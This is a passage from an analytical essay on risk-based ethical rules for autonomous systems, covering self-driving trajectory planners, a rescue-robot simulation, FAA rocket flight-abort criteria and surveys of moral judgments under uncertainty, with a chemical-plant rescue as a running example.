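Next, the planner sorts the trajectories into four levels. The lowest level holds trajectories the car physically cannot follow, and the second holds those whose planned path ends in a collision. The third holds those that exceed a *maximum acceptable risk*, and the top level holds the valid ones. The planner always selects from the highest non-empty level, so the rule is a strict order of priorities with a built-in limit on risk. If staying behind a cyclist is within the limit and overtaking is not, the car stays behind.

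Within that level, a weighted sum decides. Maximum acceptable risk is the only one of the five principles that works as a limit. The other four become cost terms:

- *Lowest overall risk*: J_B = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ, the average risk of the n road users.
- *Equal treatment*: J_E is the average of the difference |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs of road users.
- *Priority for the worst-off*: J_M = (max Hᵢ)^γ, the worst injury that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is. The exponent γ is at least 1. Because H is below 1, a higher exponent shrinks the term, which partly makes up for ignoring the probability.
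- *Responsibility*: J_R = Σ rᵢRᵢ, where rᵢ runs from 0 to just under 1 and is higher for people who bear more responsibility for the danger.

Geisslinger and colleagues combine them as

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R.

The minus sign means the planner gives less weight to a risk if the person exposed to it is responsible for it. The planner assigns responsibility on three grounds. First, a road user may be breaking a traffic rule, which the planner detects by mapping everywhere that person could legally go and checking whether the collision would happen outside that area. Second, drivers of heavy motor vehicles always bear a little responsibility because of the danger their vehicles pose. Third, a road user may have had more room to avoid the collision, such as the driver behind in a rear-end crash.

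If valid trajectories exist, the planner adds penalties for discomfort and slow progress. If none exist, it uses only J_Risk. It follows the trajectory with the lowest total penalty for one time step, then repeats the process.

### What the simulations compared

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others built by hand to be dangerous. They weighted the principles equally. For comparison, they ran a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk.

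Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the comparison used the 100 highest values for each group of road users. The ethical planner kept the car's risk about as low as the selfish planner did and clearly lowered the risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. They still faced high risks because a collision hurts them more. Geisslinger and colleagues chart these results but do not state how large the reductions were.

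The simulated crashes are a better test than the planner's own risk estimate, because a planner that minimises that estimate should score well on it. They gave weaker support, since total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and to the small number of crashes.

The tests also left out much that would matter on a road. The collision probabilities allowed for errors in predicting other people's movements but ignored errors in the car's sensors and steering. The simulated road users never reacted to the car, so Geisslinger and colleagues did not test the responsibility term. They set no general value for the maximum acceptable risk or for the weights, which Geisslinger's dissertation later took from a survey of users. As of February 2023, the planner had run only in simulation, although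 the Technical University of Munich, where its designers worked, planned to try it on a research vehicle (TUM, 2023).

### Principles that pull against each other

Kirchmair and Paulo responded to the planner in the journal that published it, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues report the objection that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles directly conflict in certain scenarios.

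A planner that weighs equality of risk as well as overall risk can choose a trajectory that makes some people less safe and nobody safer. Suppose one trajectory gives a cyclist a risk of 2% and the car's passengers a risk of 0.1%. The average is 1.05% and the difference is 1.9%, so with equal weights the two terms add up to 2.95%. A second trajectory leaves the cyclist's risk at 2% and raises the passengers' risk to 1%. The average rises to 1.5%, but the difference falls to 1.0%, so the total falls to 2.5% and, other things being equal, the planner chooses the second trajectory. Keeping the weight on equality below half the weight on overall risk would prevent this for any number of road users.

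The responsibility term, J_R, has a similar problem as printed. J_B is divided by the number of road users, n, but J_R is not. With four road users, increasing the danger to a person whose rᵢ is above a quarter would therefore lower the sum of the two terms. Geisslinger and colleagues gave both terms the same weight to prevent this, which would work if J_R were also divided by n.

The principles also rank the plant's options differently. For its 205 people, J_B is the expected number of deaths divided by 205, so it ranks C first. J_E ranks A first, because acting now leaves the smallest gap between the workers' risk and the residents'. With equal weights, the two terms total 0.008 for A, 0.011 for C and 0.029 for B. The controller would therefore act without sounding the siren, partly because the siren makes the residents so much safer than the workers.

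J_M measures the worst injury to any one person. Because somebody might die under each option, it doesn't distinguish between them, and a release that kills 200 people counts no more than one that kills a single resident. A planner can therefore include a term for the worst outcome and still give a catastrophe no extra weight. This matters little for a car, which can seldom kill more than a few people at once, but it makes the formula a poor choice for a plant controller.

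### Later planners

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that Geisslinger's planner estimates every risk from the car's point of view. When a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its planner has the car's intended path and may correctly rate the manoeuvre as safe. The other driver does not know that path and could react badly. Their own planner calculates the risk between the car and each other road user twice, once using the car's information about that road user and once using what that road user probably knows about the car. It can minimise the first figure, the second or the average of the two.

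They simulated 683 scenarios at junctions, merging lanes and a motorway. Compared with considering only the car's viewpoint, using the average raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. These percentages have different baselines, so comparing them doesn't prove that the exchange was worthwhile, but total risk fell or stayed level. Considering only other people's viewpoints gave the highest total risk, because it put the car in considerable danger without reliably making others much safer.

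The planner also merged into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict the car's movements well, but slowed down and used a larger gap when they could not. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the levels of predictability by hand because models of what other drivers expect are still at an early stage. As in the earlier tests, the other vehicles did not react.

Li and Okhrin kept Geisslinger's harm formula and three of the cost terms, leaving out responsibility, but used them to train a driving program by trial and error. The program earns a reward for good driving and must keep its average ethical cost below a limit, η. Training solves

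max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of [J(π) − λ(D(π) − η)],

where π is the program's way of driving, J its expected reward and D its expected ethical cost. The number λ works like a weight that adjusts itself. It rises while the program exceeds the limit and falls when the program is within it.

Li and Okhrin trained the program on 1,300 recorded traffic scenes and tested it on 75 others. With the strictest limit, the average risk to other road users was 0.071, against 0.398 for a standard program with no ethical cost. The car's own risk also fell, from 0.082 to 0.029. Even a version that counted only the car's own risk lowered the risk to others to 0.099, probably because smoother driving is safer for everyone. The results varied widely between scenes, and the tests assumed that the car perceived its surroundings accurately.

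A limit of this type applies to the average, so a program could comply by driving very safely on ordinary days and taking large risks in emergencies. Choosing at random can also reduce expected deaths under such a limit. If the plant's engineers limited the average chance of a release to 0.1% per fire, a controller could comply by choosing C in one fire out of five and waiting in the rest. The expected deaths would fall from 2.00 to 1.77, but each group of workers would depend on a random draw. An engineer who wants to protect bystanders in every fire has to apply the limit to each decision separately.

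### Five rescue robots

A search-and-rescue simulation shows the drawbacks of a strict rule more clearly than the driving tests do. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) sent a simulated rescue vehicle across a 20-by-20 grid with five victims and five hazard zones. A user assigned one victim to the vehicle, which could carry two. Each victim had to be picked up within 45 time units. Entering a hazard zone always counted as a violation, and in one of the two conditions each step into a zone also took six time units instead of one.

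Five designs ran on the same 1,000 random maps. The table gives the share on which each one saved the assigned victim.

| Design | Detours for other victims | Avoids hazard zones | Hazards cost time | Hazards cost no extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | 72.6% | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | Lowest of the five | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | Low | 50.7% |
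| Dutiful | Only if it can still save the assigned victim | Yes | 81.2% | 81.1% |

The amoral and deontic designs both pursue only the assigned victim, so the difference between them comes from the ban on hazard zones. When the zones were harmless and caused no delay, the ban reduced successful rescues from 100% to 81.1%. Five 16-cell zones can cover up to a fifth of the map, so many of the victims who were not rescued may have been inside one. When the zones did cause delays, the ban improved the results, because the amoral vehicle often lost more time in the zones than it saved by taking the shorter route.

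The three designs that avoid hazards committed no violations in either condition, while the utilitarian design committed the most when hazards cost time. It also saved more victims in total than the amoral one, but Muñoz-Avila and colleagues found that its detours often cost the assigned victim's life. It scores a situation as

U = 100 · rescued + 50 · carrying − 100 · dead − hazard exposure − time,

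and accepts a detour if the score would be higher just after picking up the extra victim. The new passenger adds 50 points at once. If the assigned victim dies later because of the delay, the loss of 100 points comes too late to affect the decision.

So the poor result is weak evidence against utilitarian ethics, because the program did not maximise the number of people saved. The dutiful design first checks that it can still reach the assigned victim in time. When hazards caused no delay, it saved 1.54 people per map, compared with 1.36 for the otherwise very similar utilitarian-deontic design, so keeping the promise to one victim saved more people overall. A utilitarian program that looked further ahead might have done as well without a duty to the assigned victim.

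The hazards in this simulation endanger no bystanders, and the deadlines are known exactly, so the plant's engineers can't use the experiment to decide how much weight to give the residents. But it gives them a reason to measure a ban's drawbacks before installing it.

### How the code can fail

A program may have firm limits that no option meets. Waiting at the plant meets any limit on bystander deaths because it puts no bystander at risk. But if the fire had a 0.2% chance of killing someone in the streets while the controller waited, all three options would exceed a limit of 0.1%, and a simple optimisation program would return no answer.

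Geisslinger's levels avoid this by moving to the next level down, but the limit then stops applying in the very situations it was meant for. Suppose the controller may expose nobody to more than a 1% risk of death. No option keeps the workers within that limit, so the controller moves to the lower level and compares all three options by their weighted sums. With equal weights, it selects A, the most dangerous option for the residents. The residents would lose the limit's protection because the workers were in too much danger. Separate limits for workers and residents would solve this problem, but the engineers would have to justify two numbers.

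Another remedy is to allow options over the limit but penalize the excess. With a limit of 0.1%, C is over by 0.4 percentage points, and the controller selects C unless the penalty is above about 2.9 expected deaths per percentage point. The program always returns an option, and a slight excess is penalized less than a large one. But the penalty is a weight, so the engineers must again decide how many workers' lives justify a given risk to residents.

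Strict priorities fail in a different way, because a trivial difference on the first measure overrides any benefit on the next. The obvious remedy is to ignore small differences, but this can make the ranking circular. Take three rescue plans:

| Plan | Chance of a release | Expected deaths among workers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 2.0 |
| Second | 0.4% | 1.5 |
| Third | 0.8% | 1.0 |

If the controller ignores differences of up to 0.5 percentage points, the second plan beats the first and the third beats the second, yet the first beats the third. Engineers can avoid this cycle by keeping only the plans within 0.5 points of the safest one available. The controller then selects the second plan. But if a fault makes the first plan unavailable, the second becomes the safest and the third is within 0.5 points of it. The controller then switches to the third plan, which doubles the chance of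 a release, even though it would not have used the first plan anyway.

Weighted sums avoid these jumps, but engineers often set the weights in ordinary conditions, which may reveal little about emergencies. Suppose that in a typical alarm at the plant, opening a valve prevents 0.01 expected deaths among workers and has a one in a million chance of killing 200 residents. The controller opens the valve for any weight on bystanders below 50, so engineers could watch thousands of such alarms without learning whether the weight was 1 or 40. In the fire, however, any weight above 1.75 reverses the choice between A and B.

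Training has the same difficulty. Li and Okhrin found that the ethical cost was usually close to zero and only occasionally very high, so the program had few chances to learn from danger. They stored past moments and replayed the ones that the program had predicted badly, including those where it had misjudged the ethical cost. Under the same limit, the risk to others was 0.071 with this extra replay and 0.165 without it. A version that put the ethical cost into the reward as an ordinary penalty scored 0.158, so the limit seems to have achieved little until the program saw enough dangerous moments.

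Replay distorts how common danger appears to be. Li and Okhrin correct for this by giving the repeated moments less influence on each update. Replay also can't supply a danger that never occurred in training, so the plant's engineers would have to add simulated releases, and the controller would learn any errors in those simulations. The engineers should also test the finished program on emergencies where they have already agreed what it should do.

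Finally, Choi, in *Ethical algorithm for autonomous driving weighs risks*, describes the "freezing robot problem", in which a machine does nothing because every possible action involves some risk. The usual remedy is to accept a small risk from movement, and someone then has to decide how small. The program also has to count the harm from standing still, or it will always treat stopping as harmless.

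A controller that counts that harm can still fail to act, because it may reconsider every minute and postpone the rescue to wait for better information. In option C, a ten-minute delay raises each worker's chance of death by ten percentage points, so each minute adds only 0.05 expected deaths. If the danger keeps rising at that rate, a rescue after 35 minutes leaves the workers with the same 40% chance of death as waiting for the fire crew, and it still endangers the residents. The engineers can prevent this with a deadline, after which the controller must carry out the best option it has found. They would have to set the deadline in advance, and in some fires it will force a decision just before a sensor reading that would have changed that decision.

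## A rule in use: destroying a rocket that has gone off course

A large rocket carries enough propellant to cause a major explosion where it lands, and if it veers off course there may be only seconds to stop it. *FAA Proposed Consequence Protection Criteria for Flight Safety Systems and Flight Abort* (Wilde, 2019) describes the usual protection, a *flight safety system* that tracks the rocket and keeps calculating where it would land if its engines stopped at that moment. Before launch, engineers draw lines on a map around the places they want to protect. If the predicted landing point crosses a line, the system ends the flight by cutting the engines or by firing explosive charges that break the rocket open, so that its propellant disperses in the air instead of exploding on the ground.

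A safety officer used to track the rocket on a map and send the command to destroy it if it went off course. In an autonomous system, a computer does this, but both follow rules that people wrote before the launch. Like the plant's engineers, the designers have to specify the options (fly on or end the flight), the likely harm from each, and a limit on the danger to people who never agreed to it.

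### Two limits on the danger to the public

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, enforces the US rules, called Part 450. They date from December 2020, according to *Launch and Reentry License Requirements* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of its regulations. The FAA (2026) announced in March that all its launch and re-entry licensing would now follow Part 450.

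The rules define risk in terms of *casualties*, meaning people who are seriously injured or killed. Under the eCFR's *Safety criteria*, a launch may go ahead only if the expected number of casualties among the public, including those from debris, toxic releases and blast waves, is at most 0.0001. That is an average of one casualty per ten thousand launches. Each member of the public may face at most a one in a million chance of becoming a casualty, but the limit for people working at neighbouring sites is one in 100,000.

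The first limit is an ordinary expected-harm calculation, so a failure that would shower a city with debris can pass if it is unlikely enough. Part 450 therefore adds a separate test for "high consequence" events in *uncontrolled areas*, where the operator cannot keep people out. An operator can meet it with an abort system or a long record of reliability. The other way is to show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 *conditional expected casualties*. This is the average number of casualties given that a particular failure has happened:

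E[casualties | failure] = EC(failure) / P(failure).

Here P(failure) is the probability of the failure and EC(failure) is its contribution to the expected casualties for the whole mission. Suppose a steering fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would hurt 0.05 people on average if it did. It adds 0.00005 to the mission's total, which is half the first limit. Dividing that contribution by the fault's probability gives a conditional figure of 0.05, which is fifty times the threshold in the second test. If the engineers made the fault ten times rarer, its contribution to the total would fall to 0.000005, but the conditional figure would stay at 0.05 unless they also made the fault less harmful.

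Dividing out the failure probability is meant to keep the result from depending on it, as the FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) explains. According to Wilde, that probability is typically the largest source of uncertainty in estimates of public risk. Even the most reliable expendable rockets have failed on roughly 1% of flights. New rockets from experienced manufacturers have failed on about 30% of their first launches, and those from newcomers about twice as often. If an engineer is too optimistic about a rocket's reliability, the rocket can still pass the first test by mistake, but that optimism does not affect the second.

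This partly answers the problem Ord and colleagues raised about flawed risk estimates. An operator can't dismiss a failure for being improbable, because "reasonably foreseeable" has no minimum probability. It covers any failure that a methodical examination of the whole system would identify, and the FAA adds that brainstorming is not methodical enough. But the engineers can still misjudge a failure's consequences, or fail to identify it and so leave it out of the calculation.

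The test also gives catastrophe less weight than its name suggests, because the conditional figure is still an average. Wilde shows what an average leaves out with the example of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up over Texas in 2003. A study for the accident investigators put the chance of at least one casualty on the ground at about one in five, and the chance of two or more at about a tenth of that. If the shuttle had come down one orbit later and the debris had hit Houston, at least one casualty would have been almost certain, and the chance of three or more would have been at least a tenth of that. A *risk profile*, similar to the frequency-number curve for hazardous plants, shows this difference. The FAA may accept one in place of the conditional average if it provides equivalent safety.

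### How reliable the abort system must be

The conditional figure also determines what kind of abort system a rocket needs. Engineers calculate it as if there were no such system:

| Conditional expected casualties in uncontrolled areas | Abort system required on this ground |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.001 | None |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | Safety-critical |
| Above 0.01 | Highly reliable |

A rocket in the first row may still need an abort system to meet the limit for the whole mission.

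For a highly reliable system, the FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) lets engineers assume a reliability of 99.9%. The requirement for the middle row was 97.5% in Wilde's account of the proposed rule and 90% in draft guidance in the FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), both at 95% confidence. In the draft, reliability also includes not destroying a healthy rocket.

The middle row, which allows an abort system to fail one time in ten, covers only failures with limited consequences. At the top of that row, a failure would cause 0.01 casualties on average without an abort. With a 10% chance that the abort fails, the average falls to 0.001, the level at which no abort system is necessary. A 99.9% reliable system also brings the average down to 0.001 when a failure would otherwise hurt one person on average. These calculations ignore any harm the abort itself might cause.

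For a failure that would hurt 20 people on average, even the better system leaves an average of 0.02 people hurt. A further rule limits average casualties to 0.01 per off-course failure, and engineers must include the chance that the abort system doesn't work. An operator can instead use a standard that requires a highly reliable abort system to keep all dangerous debris out of uncontrolled areas whenever it works. The 0.01 limit then doesn't apply, but a failed abort still counts towards the limit for the whole mission.

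Operators do not need an abort system if they demonstrate that a vehicle is reliable enough, but this takes far more evidence than is available for a new rocket. The FAA's example is a failure rate of 8 in a million flights. Showing this with only 50% confidence would take about 87,000 flights without a failure. The FAA expects that only the aircraft that carry some rockets to their release point will qualify at first.

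### When to end the flight

An autonomous system needs exact instructions for each situation in which it must act. The first is when the rocket can no longer achieve a *useful mission*. A rocket that has left its planned path may still be able to achieve one, for example by reaching a different orbit. Once it can't, the system must prevent further flight from adding to the risk in uncontrolled areas.

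Being off course is therefore not always a reason to destroy a rocket. The FAA mentions an Ariane 5 that flew in the wrong direction on 25 January 2018, and attributes such flights mostly to mistakes in the data entered into the software. The rocket may otherwise be working normally. In the FAA's view, it should keep flying as long as the expected casualties along its actual path stay within the limit for a planned mission. If they would exceed that limit, the system must end the flight before they do.

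The system next checks the rocket before it flies over populated land, at a line that engineers often call a gate. It compares measurements such as tank pressure, acceleration and direction with ranges set before the launch. The rocket may cross if the measurements are normal. If they suggest that it can't complete a useful mission, the system ends the flight there, usually while the debris will still fall into the sea. Waiting for clearer evidence of a fault could mean having to destroy the rocket above a town.

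The decision is harder when the tracking data stop, because the rocket may be working normally with a broken sensor, or the same fault may have knocked out both the data and the steering. Destroying a working rocket would drop debris for no reason. The FAA recommends a countdown, with its length fixed in advance for each state the rocket might be in when the data stop. If the data don't return before the countdown ends, the system aborts the flight. The operator can choose whether the countdown must end before the rocket could cross a safety line, leave the limits of a useful mission, or endanger people in an uncontrolled area. If the rocket was already beyond the limits of a useful mission when the data stopped, the system normally aborts at once. If it was already endangering a populated area, the system waits until a rocket flying normally would have passed that area.

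The engineers only need to calculate how soon a failed rocket could reach people, which is much easier than estimating the probability that the rocket has failed.

All these instructions are subject to a requirement to take the lower-risk course. A destroyed rocket still falls as debris, so aborting over a town can hurt more people than letting a doomed rocket fly past. Engineers must set the safety lines to avoid an abort that would put the public at greater total risk than continued flight. The FAA recommends calculating the conditional expected casualties for both courses in each simulated malfunction. It also recommends placing the lines where an abort would do the least harm, rather than at the last point where the harm would still be within the limit.

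A machine also has to be able to evaluate the instructions during the flight. It would need to know the future to follow "Abort if the rocket is going to endanger this town", and it would need judgement to follow "Abort if the rocket is obviously erratic". The FAA lets a safety officer keep the second instruction as a precaution against unforeseen failures, but an operator can't rely on it for foreseeable ones.

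Finally, engineers have to allow for the delay between the rocket crossing a line and the abort taking effect, for example when no thrust remains. Hardware usually adds less than a second, while a human officer, if there is one, usually adds the most. An automatic system can be late too, as the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship rocket showed in April 2023. SpaceX reported that the autonomous system gave the destruct command after the rocket began to tumble, and that all the detonators fired, but the rocket broke up only after an unexpected delay. The FAA then required corrective actions that included further testing of the abort system.

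### The simulations behind the figures

The FAA recommends calculating conditional expected casualties separately for each type of failure and each second of flight. Longer intervals can hide a short period of danger. If a failing rocket would threaten a town during only two seconds of a 100-second phase, averaging over the phase would make the danger look fifty times smaller.

Engineers must simulate at least 300 failures of each type per interval. With ten types of failure and a five-minute flight, this comes to 900,000 simulations, although they may combine neighbouring intervals when the results are stable. They must be 75% confident that the true figure is below the threshold, a lower standard than the 95% used earlier for tests of the plant's release. The FAA's own statistical method is stricter than 75% confidence requires, because a few large results sometimes account for most of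 the total.

The method also includes a shortcut. A simulated failure is "significant" if its expected casualties exceed a hundredth of the threshold. If fewer than 0.3% of the simulations are significant, the rocket passes without further calculation. With exactly 300 simulations, the rocket passes this way only if none is significant.

This shortcut would be unsafe for a hazard like the plant's release. If one simulated fire in 200 killed 200 bystanders and the rest killed none, a set of 300 simulations would have a 22% chance of including no release, and the plant would then pass even though its true conditional figure was 1.0. The problem is smaller for rockets because each simulated failure averages over the many places where fragments might land, and each second of flight usually has its own 300 simulations. An engineer who ran only 300 simulations for the plant would have neither advantage.

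Experience provides little further check on these models. According to Wilde, no US space launch had caused a casualty among the public by 2019. But the permitted risk is so low that a thousand launches at ten times that risk would cause only one casualty on average.

### Where the thresholds come from

The FAA based its thresholds on the principle that rockets should endanger people on the ground no more than ordinary aircraft do. It examined 12,644 fatal accidents involving fixed-wing general aviation aircraft in the US between 1982 and 2019. In 117 of these accidents, or about one in 108, somebody on the ground died. The average was about 0.01 ground deaths per fatal accident, close to the threshold for a highly reliable abort system. The threshold for needing no abort system is ten times lower.

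The aviation figure includes only deaths, but the thresholds also include serious injuries. Aircraft accidents cause about three times as many ground casualties as ground deaths, so a limit of 0.01 casualties is about a third of the average number of ground casualties for general aviation. The FAA considers this a suitable margin for errors in the simulations.

That comparison is per accident, though, and rockets have accidents far more often than aircraft. A general aviation aircraft has a fatal accident on about 8 in a million flights. If a rocket fails on 1% of flights and both kinds of accident cause an average of 0.01 casualties, a rocket flight has 1,250 times the expected casualties of an aircraft flight. Such a rocket would exactly reach the limit of 0.0001 expected casualties for the whole mission. To stay within that limit, a new rocket with a 30% chance of failure could cause an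 average of only about 0.0003 casualties per failure.

The result also depends on which aircraft the FAA uses as the benchmark. Wilde reports an average of about 0.9 ground deaths per fatal airline accident, which would have supported a threshold roughly ninety times higher. The FAA does use airliners when it considers how reliable a vehicle must be to fly without an abort system, drawing a line between one point for general aviation and another for airliners. Airliner accidents cause a hundred times as many ground deaths on average as general aviation accidents, but the tolerable failure rate for airliners is only ten times lower, so the tolerable expected harm rises along the line as accidents get worse. By contrast, the former Dutch criterion for hazardous plants required accidents with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times rarer.

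Wilde also supports the 0.01 threshold by noting that safety rules for stored explosives use the same number. But those rules limit each exposed person's chance of death in an accidental explosion to 1%, while the rocket threshold covers everyone in uncontrolled areas together, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems. Past accidents, too, can show only what the public has tolerated, not whether people on the ground could reasonably object to the danger.

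The thresholds and casualty limits were still in force on 13 August 2026, although the government has been loosening other launch rules. *Cleared for Launch* (Inman, Stimers and Perry, 2026) reports that an executive order of August 2025 aimed to increase the number of launches substantially by 2030. In July 2026 the FAA proposed waiving requirements under 13 laws, most of them environmental. The FAA describes these requirements as unnecessary to protect public health and safety, among other interests. More launches would raise the total danger even if no safety limit changed, because the limits apply to each launch separately. Wilde noted in 2019 that the FAA would consider how often launches occur when it reviewed its criteria.

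### The same limits at the plant

The fire at the chemical plant can be treated as the equivalent of the rocket's failure, with each death counting as a casualty. Given the fire, option A (act now) has 1.0 expected bystander casualties, 100 times the 0.01 that the rules generally allow from a flight abort. Option C (warn, then act) has 0.1, which is 10 times the limit. Option A would meet the limit only if the chance of a release were at most 1 in 20,000, and option C only if it were at most 1 in 2,000. These figures leave out people who survive with serious injuries, and including them would put both options further over the limit.

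The calculation starts from the fire because that better matches the FAA's approach, which starts from a failure and leaves open where the debris will fall. Starting from the release itself would instead give 200 casualties for A and 20 for C.

The limit for a whole mission can give the opposite answer. Suppose again that the plant has a serious fire once in 50 years, and treat one day of operation as a launch. A rule of always acting then leads to about 0.00005 expected bystander casualties a day, half of what Part 450 allows for a launch. Each resident's daily risk is about 1 in 3.7 million, which is also within the limit. The rule therefore passes both of these tests but fails the conditional one by a factor of 100. The choice of a day is arbitrary, though, and if we treat a week as a launch, the rule fails all three tests.

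A more serious obstacle is that these rules do not count people aboard the rocket. If the engineers left out the workers in the same way, the 2.0 expected deaths from waiting would not be counted. Waiting puts no bystander at risk, so the requirement to take the lower-risk course would forbid both A and C, however small the chance of a release, and the 0.01 threshold would make no difference.

Leaving people out does little harm when the rocket carries only cargo, because an unnecessary abort wastes only money and equipment. A launch company can also postpone a flight if conditions are bad. Nobody can postpone the fire at the plant, and too much caution can kill the people the controller is supposed to rescue. The same is true of a robot ambulance or any other machine meant to save lives.

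Rocket hazards are also easier to model than many others, because engineers can calculate how fragments fall and estimate how many people live below. Even so, when the FAA considers whether an abort system is still useful late in a flight, it treats a reduction in conditional casualties of less than a factor of two as immaterial, because of uncertainty about where people are and how the rocket would break up. By that standard, Option C's 0.85 expected deaths at the plant are a material improvement on the 2.0 for waiting, but the 1.25 for acting now are not.

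Other machines can still use much of the method. The controller could have its own gate, where it checks the scrubber's power supply and the siren before opening any valve. If a shared power failure had disabled both safeguards, the controller would detect it while there was still time to wait for the fire crew. If its gas sensors stopped working, the controller could base a countdown on how soon the pressure might burst a vessel. Engineers can estimate that time better than the chance that the sensors failed for a harmless reason.

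The engineers could also limit the conditional harm to residents, meaning the harm expected if the plant does catch fire. They then couldn't justify a dangerous rescue merely by pointing out that the plant rarely catches fire. But the limit would have to account for how many workers were trapped and how likely they were to die without a rescue, and light aircraft accidents provide no guidance on that.

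## What people and language models choose when the odds are stated

One way to set such a limit is to ask people how much danger to residents they would accept to try to rescue five trapped workers. Psychologists have asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should kill when somebody has to die, and computer scientists have put similar questions to language models. Most of these questions treat the outcomes as certain, so the few experiments that vary the odds are more useful for the plant case.

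### What the Moral Machine left out

Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose which of two groups a self-driving car should spare. The site collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, according to *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026). The scenarios varied nine factors: the characters' age, sex, social status, fitness, species and number, whether they were crossing legally, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve.

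Probability was not one of the nine factors. In Keeling's terms, the answers concern the value of outcomes, not how to reason about their chances. A visitor who spared five people instead of one did not indicate whether they would accept a 0.5% chance of killing 200 bystanders to improve five workers' chances of survival.

### Rescues with uncertain results

In *Moral Judgments Recruit Domain-General Valuation Mechanisms to Integrate Representations of Probability*, Shenhav and Greene (2010) scanned people's brains while asking how acceptable it would be to sacrifice one life to save a larger group. They varied both the size of the group and the probability that its members would die if nobody acted. If ten people have a 50% chance of dying, for example, the sacrifice saves five lives on average, the same as when five people are certain to die.

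Activity in two brain regions followed this expected number of lives. According to the Harvard Gazette (2010), many of the regions active in major moral decisions play a similar role when people and animals choose between ordinary goods such as money and food. This is some evidence against a separate "moral faculty" in the brain, but not evidence that people usually minimise expected deaths or that they ought to. The cases are also nearly the reverse of the plant, because the sacrifice is certain and the danger to the group is uncertain, so someone who rejects a certain killing in them might still accept a 1 in 200 chance of one.

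The philosopher Shang Long Yeo studied a choice that involves no killing, between rescuing more people with a lower chance of success and fewer people with a higher one. For example, a crew might have to choose between saving ten people for certain and taking a one in five chance of saving fifty. Both options save ten on average. The gamble might save no one, but it gives everyone a chance of rescue, and some philosophers see a kind of solidarity in that.

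Yeo's participants disagreed widely, and a surprising number were risk-neutral or preferred the gamble. He also checked whether their attitudes to risk shifted with the size of the probabilities in a way that looked like a mistake, which could have been a reason to dismiss their answers. He found no such shift. So an engineer can't assume that the caution people show with money carries over to lives, and no single attitude to risk could represent all of these participants.

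When a rescue involves harming someone, people seem to care about both the numbers and the act of harming. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Ratio and Probability in Moral Judgment*, ran six studies that varied the number of lives and made some outcomes probabilistic. They concluded that people are "non-consequentialists who are sensitive to expected value". A rule that gives killing extra weight fits this conclusion better than an absolute ban or a plain count of deaths does.

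Later experiments at the University of California San Diego found that people's judgements depended on where a rise in the probability of harm began, as well as on its size. People showed no such pattern for benefits, or for gains and losses of money. A rise from 0% to 0.5% adds as much expected harm as a rise from 40% to 40.5%, so expected harm can't fully describe how people judge risks of harm. The starting points differ at the plant, where the workers already face some risk and the residents initially face none.

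### Staying in lane

*How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports two studies with 1,638 participants in total. In the first, a self-driving car could brake in its lane or swerve, and it might hit another road user either way. Some versions of the question stated the probability of each collision, while others left it unknown.

Participants' judgements changed considerably with the probabilities when they knew them, and less when they did not. They tended to regard braking in lane as a reasonable default, even where it did not minimise expected losses. An engineer could program this attitude as a fixed penalty for leaving the default, which a large enough reduction in risk would outweigh.

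People may favour braking in lane because drivers expect other cars to do it, not because they object to intervening. The default at a chemical plant is less clear. It might be to wait, since that leaves the valves alone, but workers who know that the company installed the controller to rescue people may expect it to act.

### How close to drive to other people

Ordinary driving also involves a trade-off between the probability of a collision and its severity. A car between two others is least likely to hit either if it stays in the middle. If one carries five people and the other carries one, moving towards the car with one person makes a collision more likely overall, but makes hitting the car with five people less likely.

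Suppose the chance of hitting a car doubles for every ten centimetres closer the self-driving car gets to it, and a collision kills everyone in the car that is hit. If the self-driving car is empty, expected deaths are lowest when it is about 12 centimetres off centre. The total chance of a collision is then about a third higher than at the centre, but expected deaths are a quarter lower. Someone who squared the number of deaths would move the self-driving car about 23 centimetres off centre.

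Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl put this kind of choice to a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany. Each person saw one of 29 traffic situations and moved a self-driving car left or right on a screen. They knew that a collision was very unlikely but would kill everybody involved, and red bars showed how the risk to each side changed. On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, and moved it further as the difference in passenger numbers grew. They gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

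Participants did much the same when they imagined themselves inside the self-driving car, although leaving the middle raised their own risk. This is surprising because earlier surveys, in which deaths were certain, had found that people approved of cars that saved the greater number but wanted to ride in ones that protected their passengers. Participants probably didn't misunderstand the risk, since 92% of the 108 who took part in a follow-up knew that the middle was the safest position for the car. But the risk they accepted was tiny and imaginary, so the result is weak evidence of what people would buy.

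*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) extended the research to nearly 11,000 people in eight countries and found very similar preferences. Most people considered both the probability and the severity of an accident instead of just making accidents as rare as possible.

These averages rule out a policy of only avoiding collisions, but they don't identify an alternative. Minimising expected deaths and minimising squared deaths both favour moving towards the emptier car, so only the distance moved can distinguish them. Far fewer people are also at risk than at the plant, and someone who cares about the difference between one passenger and five may have no settled view about 200 neighbours.

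### Whether surveys should set the rule

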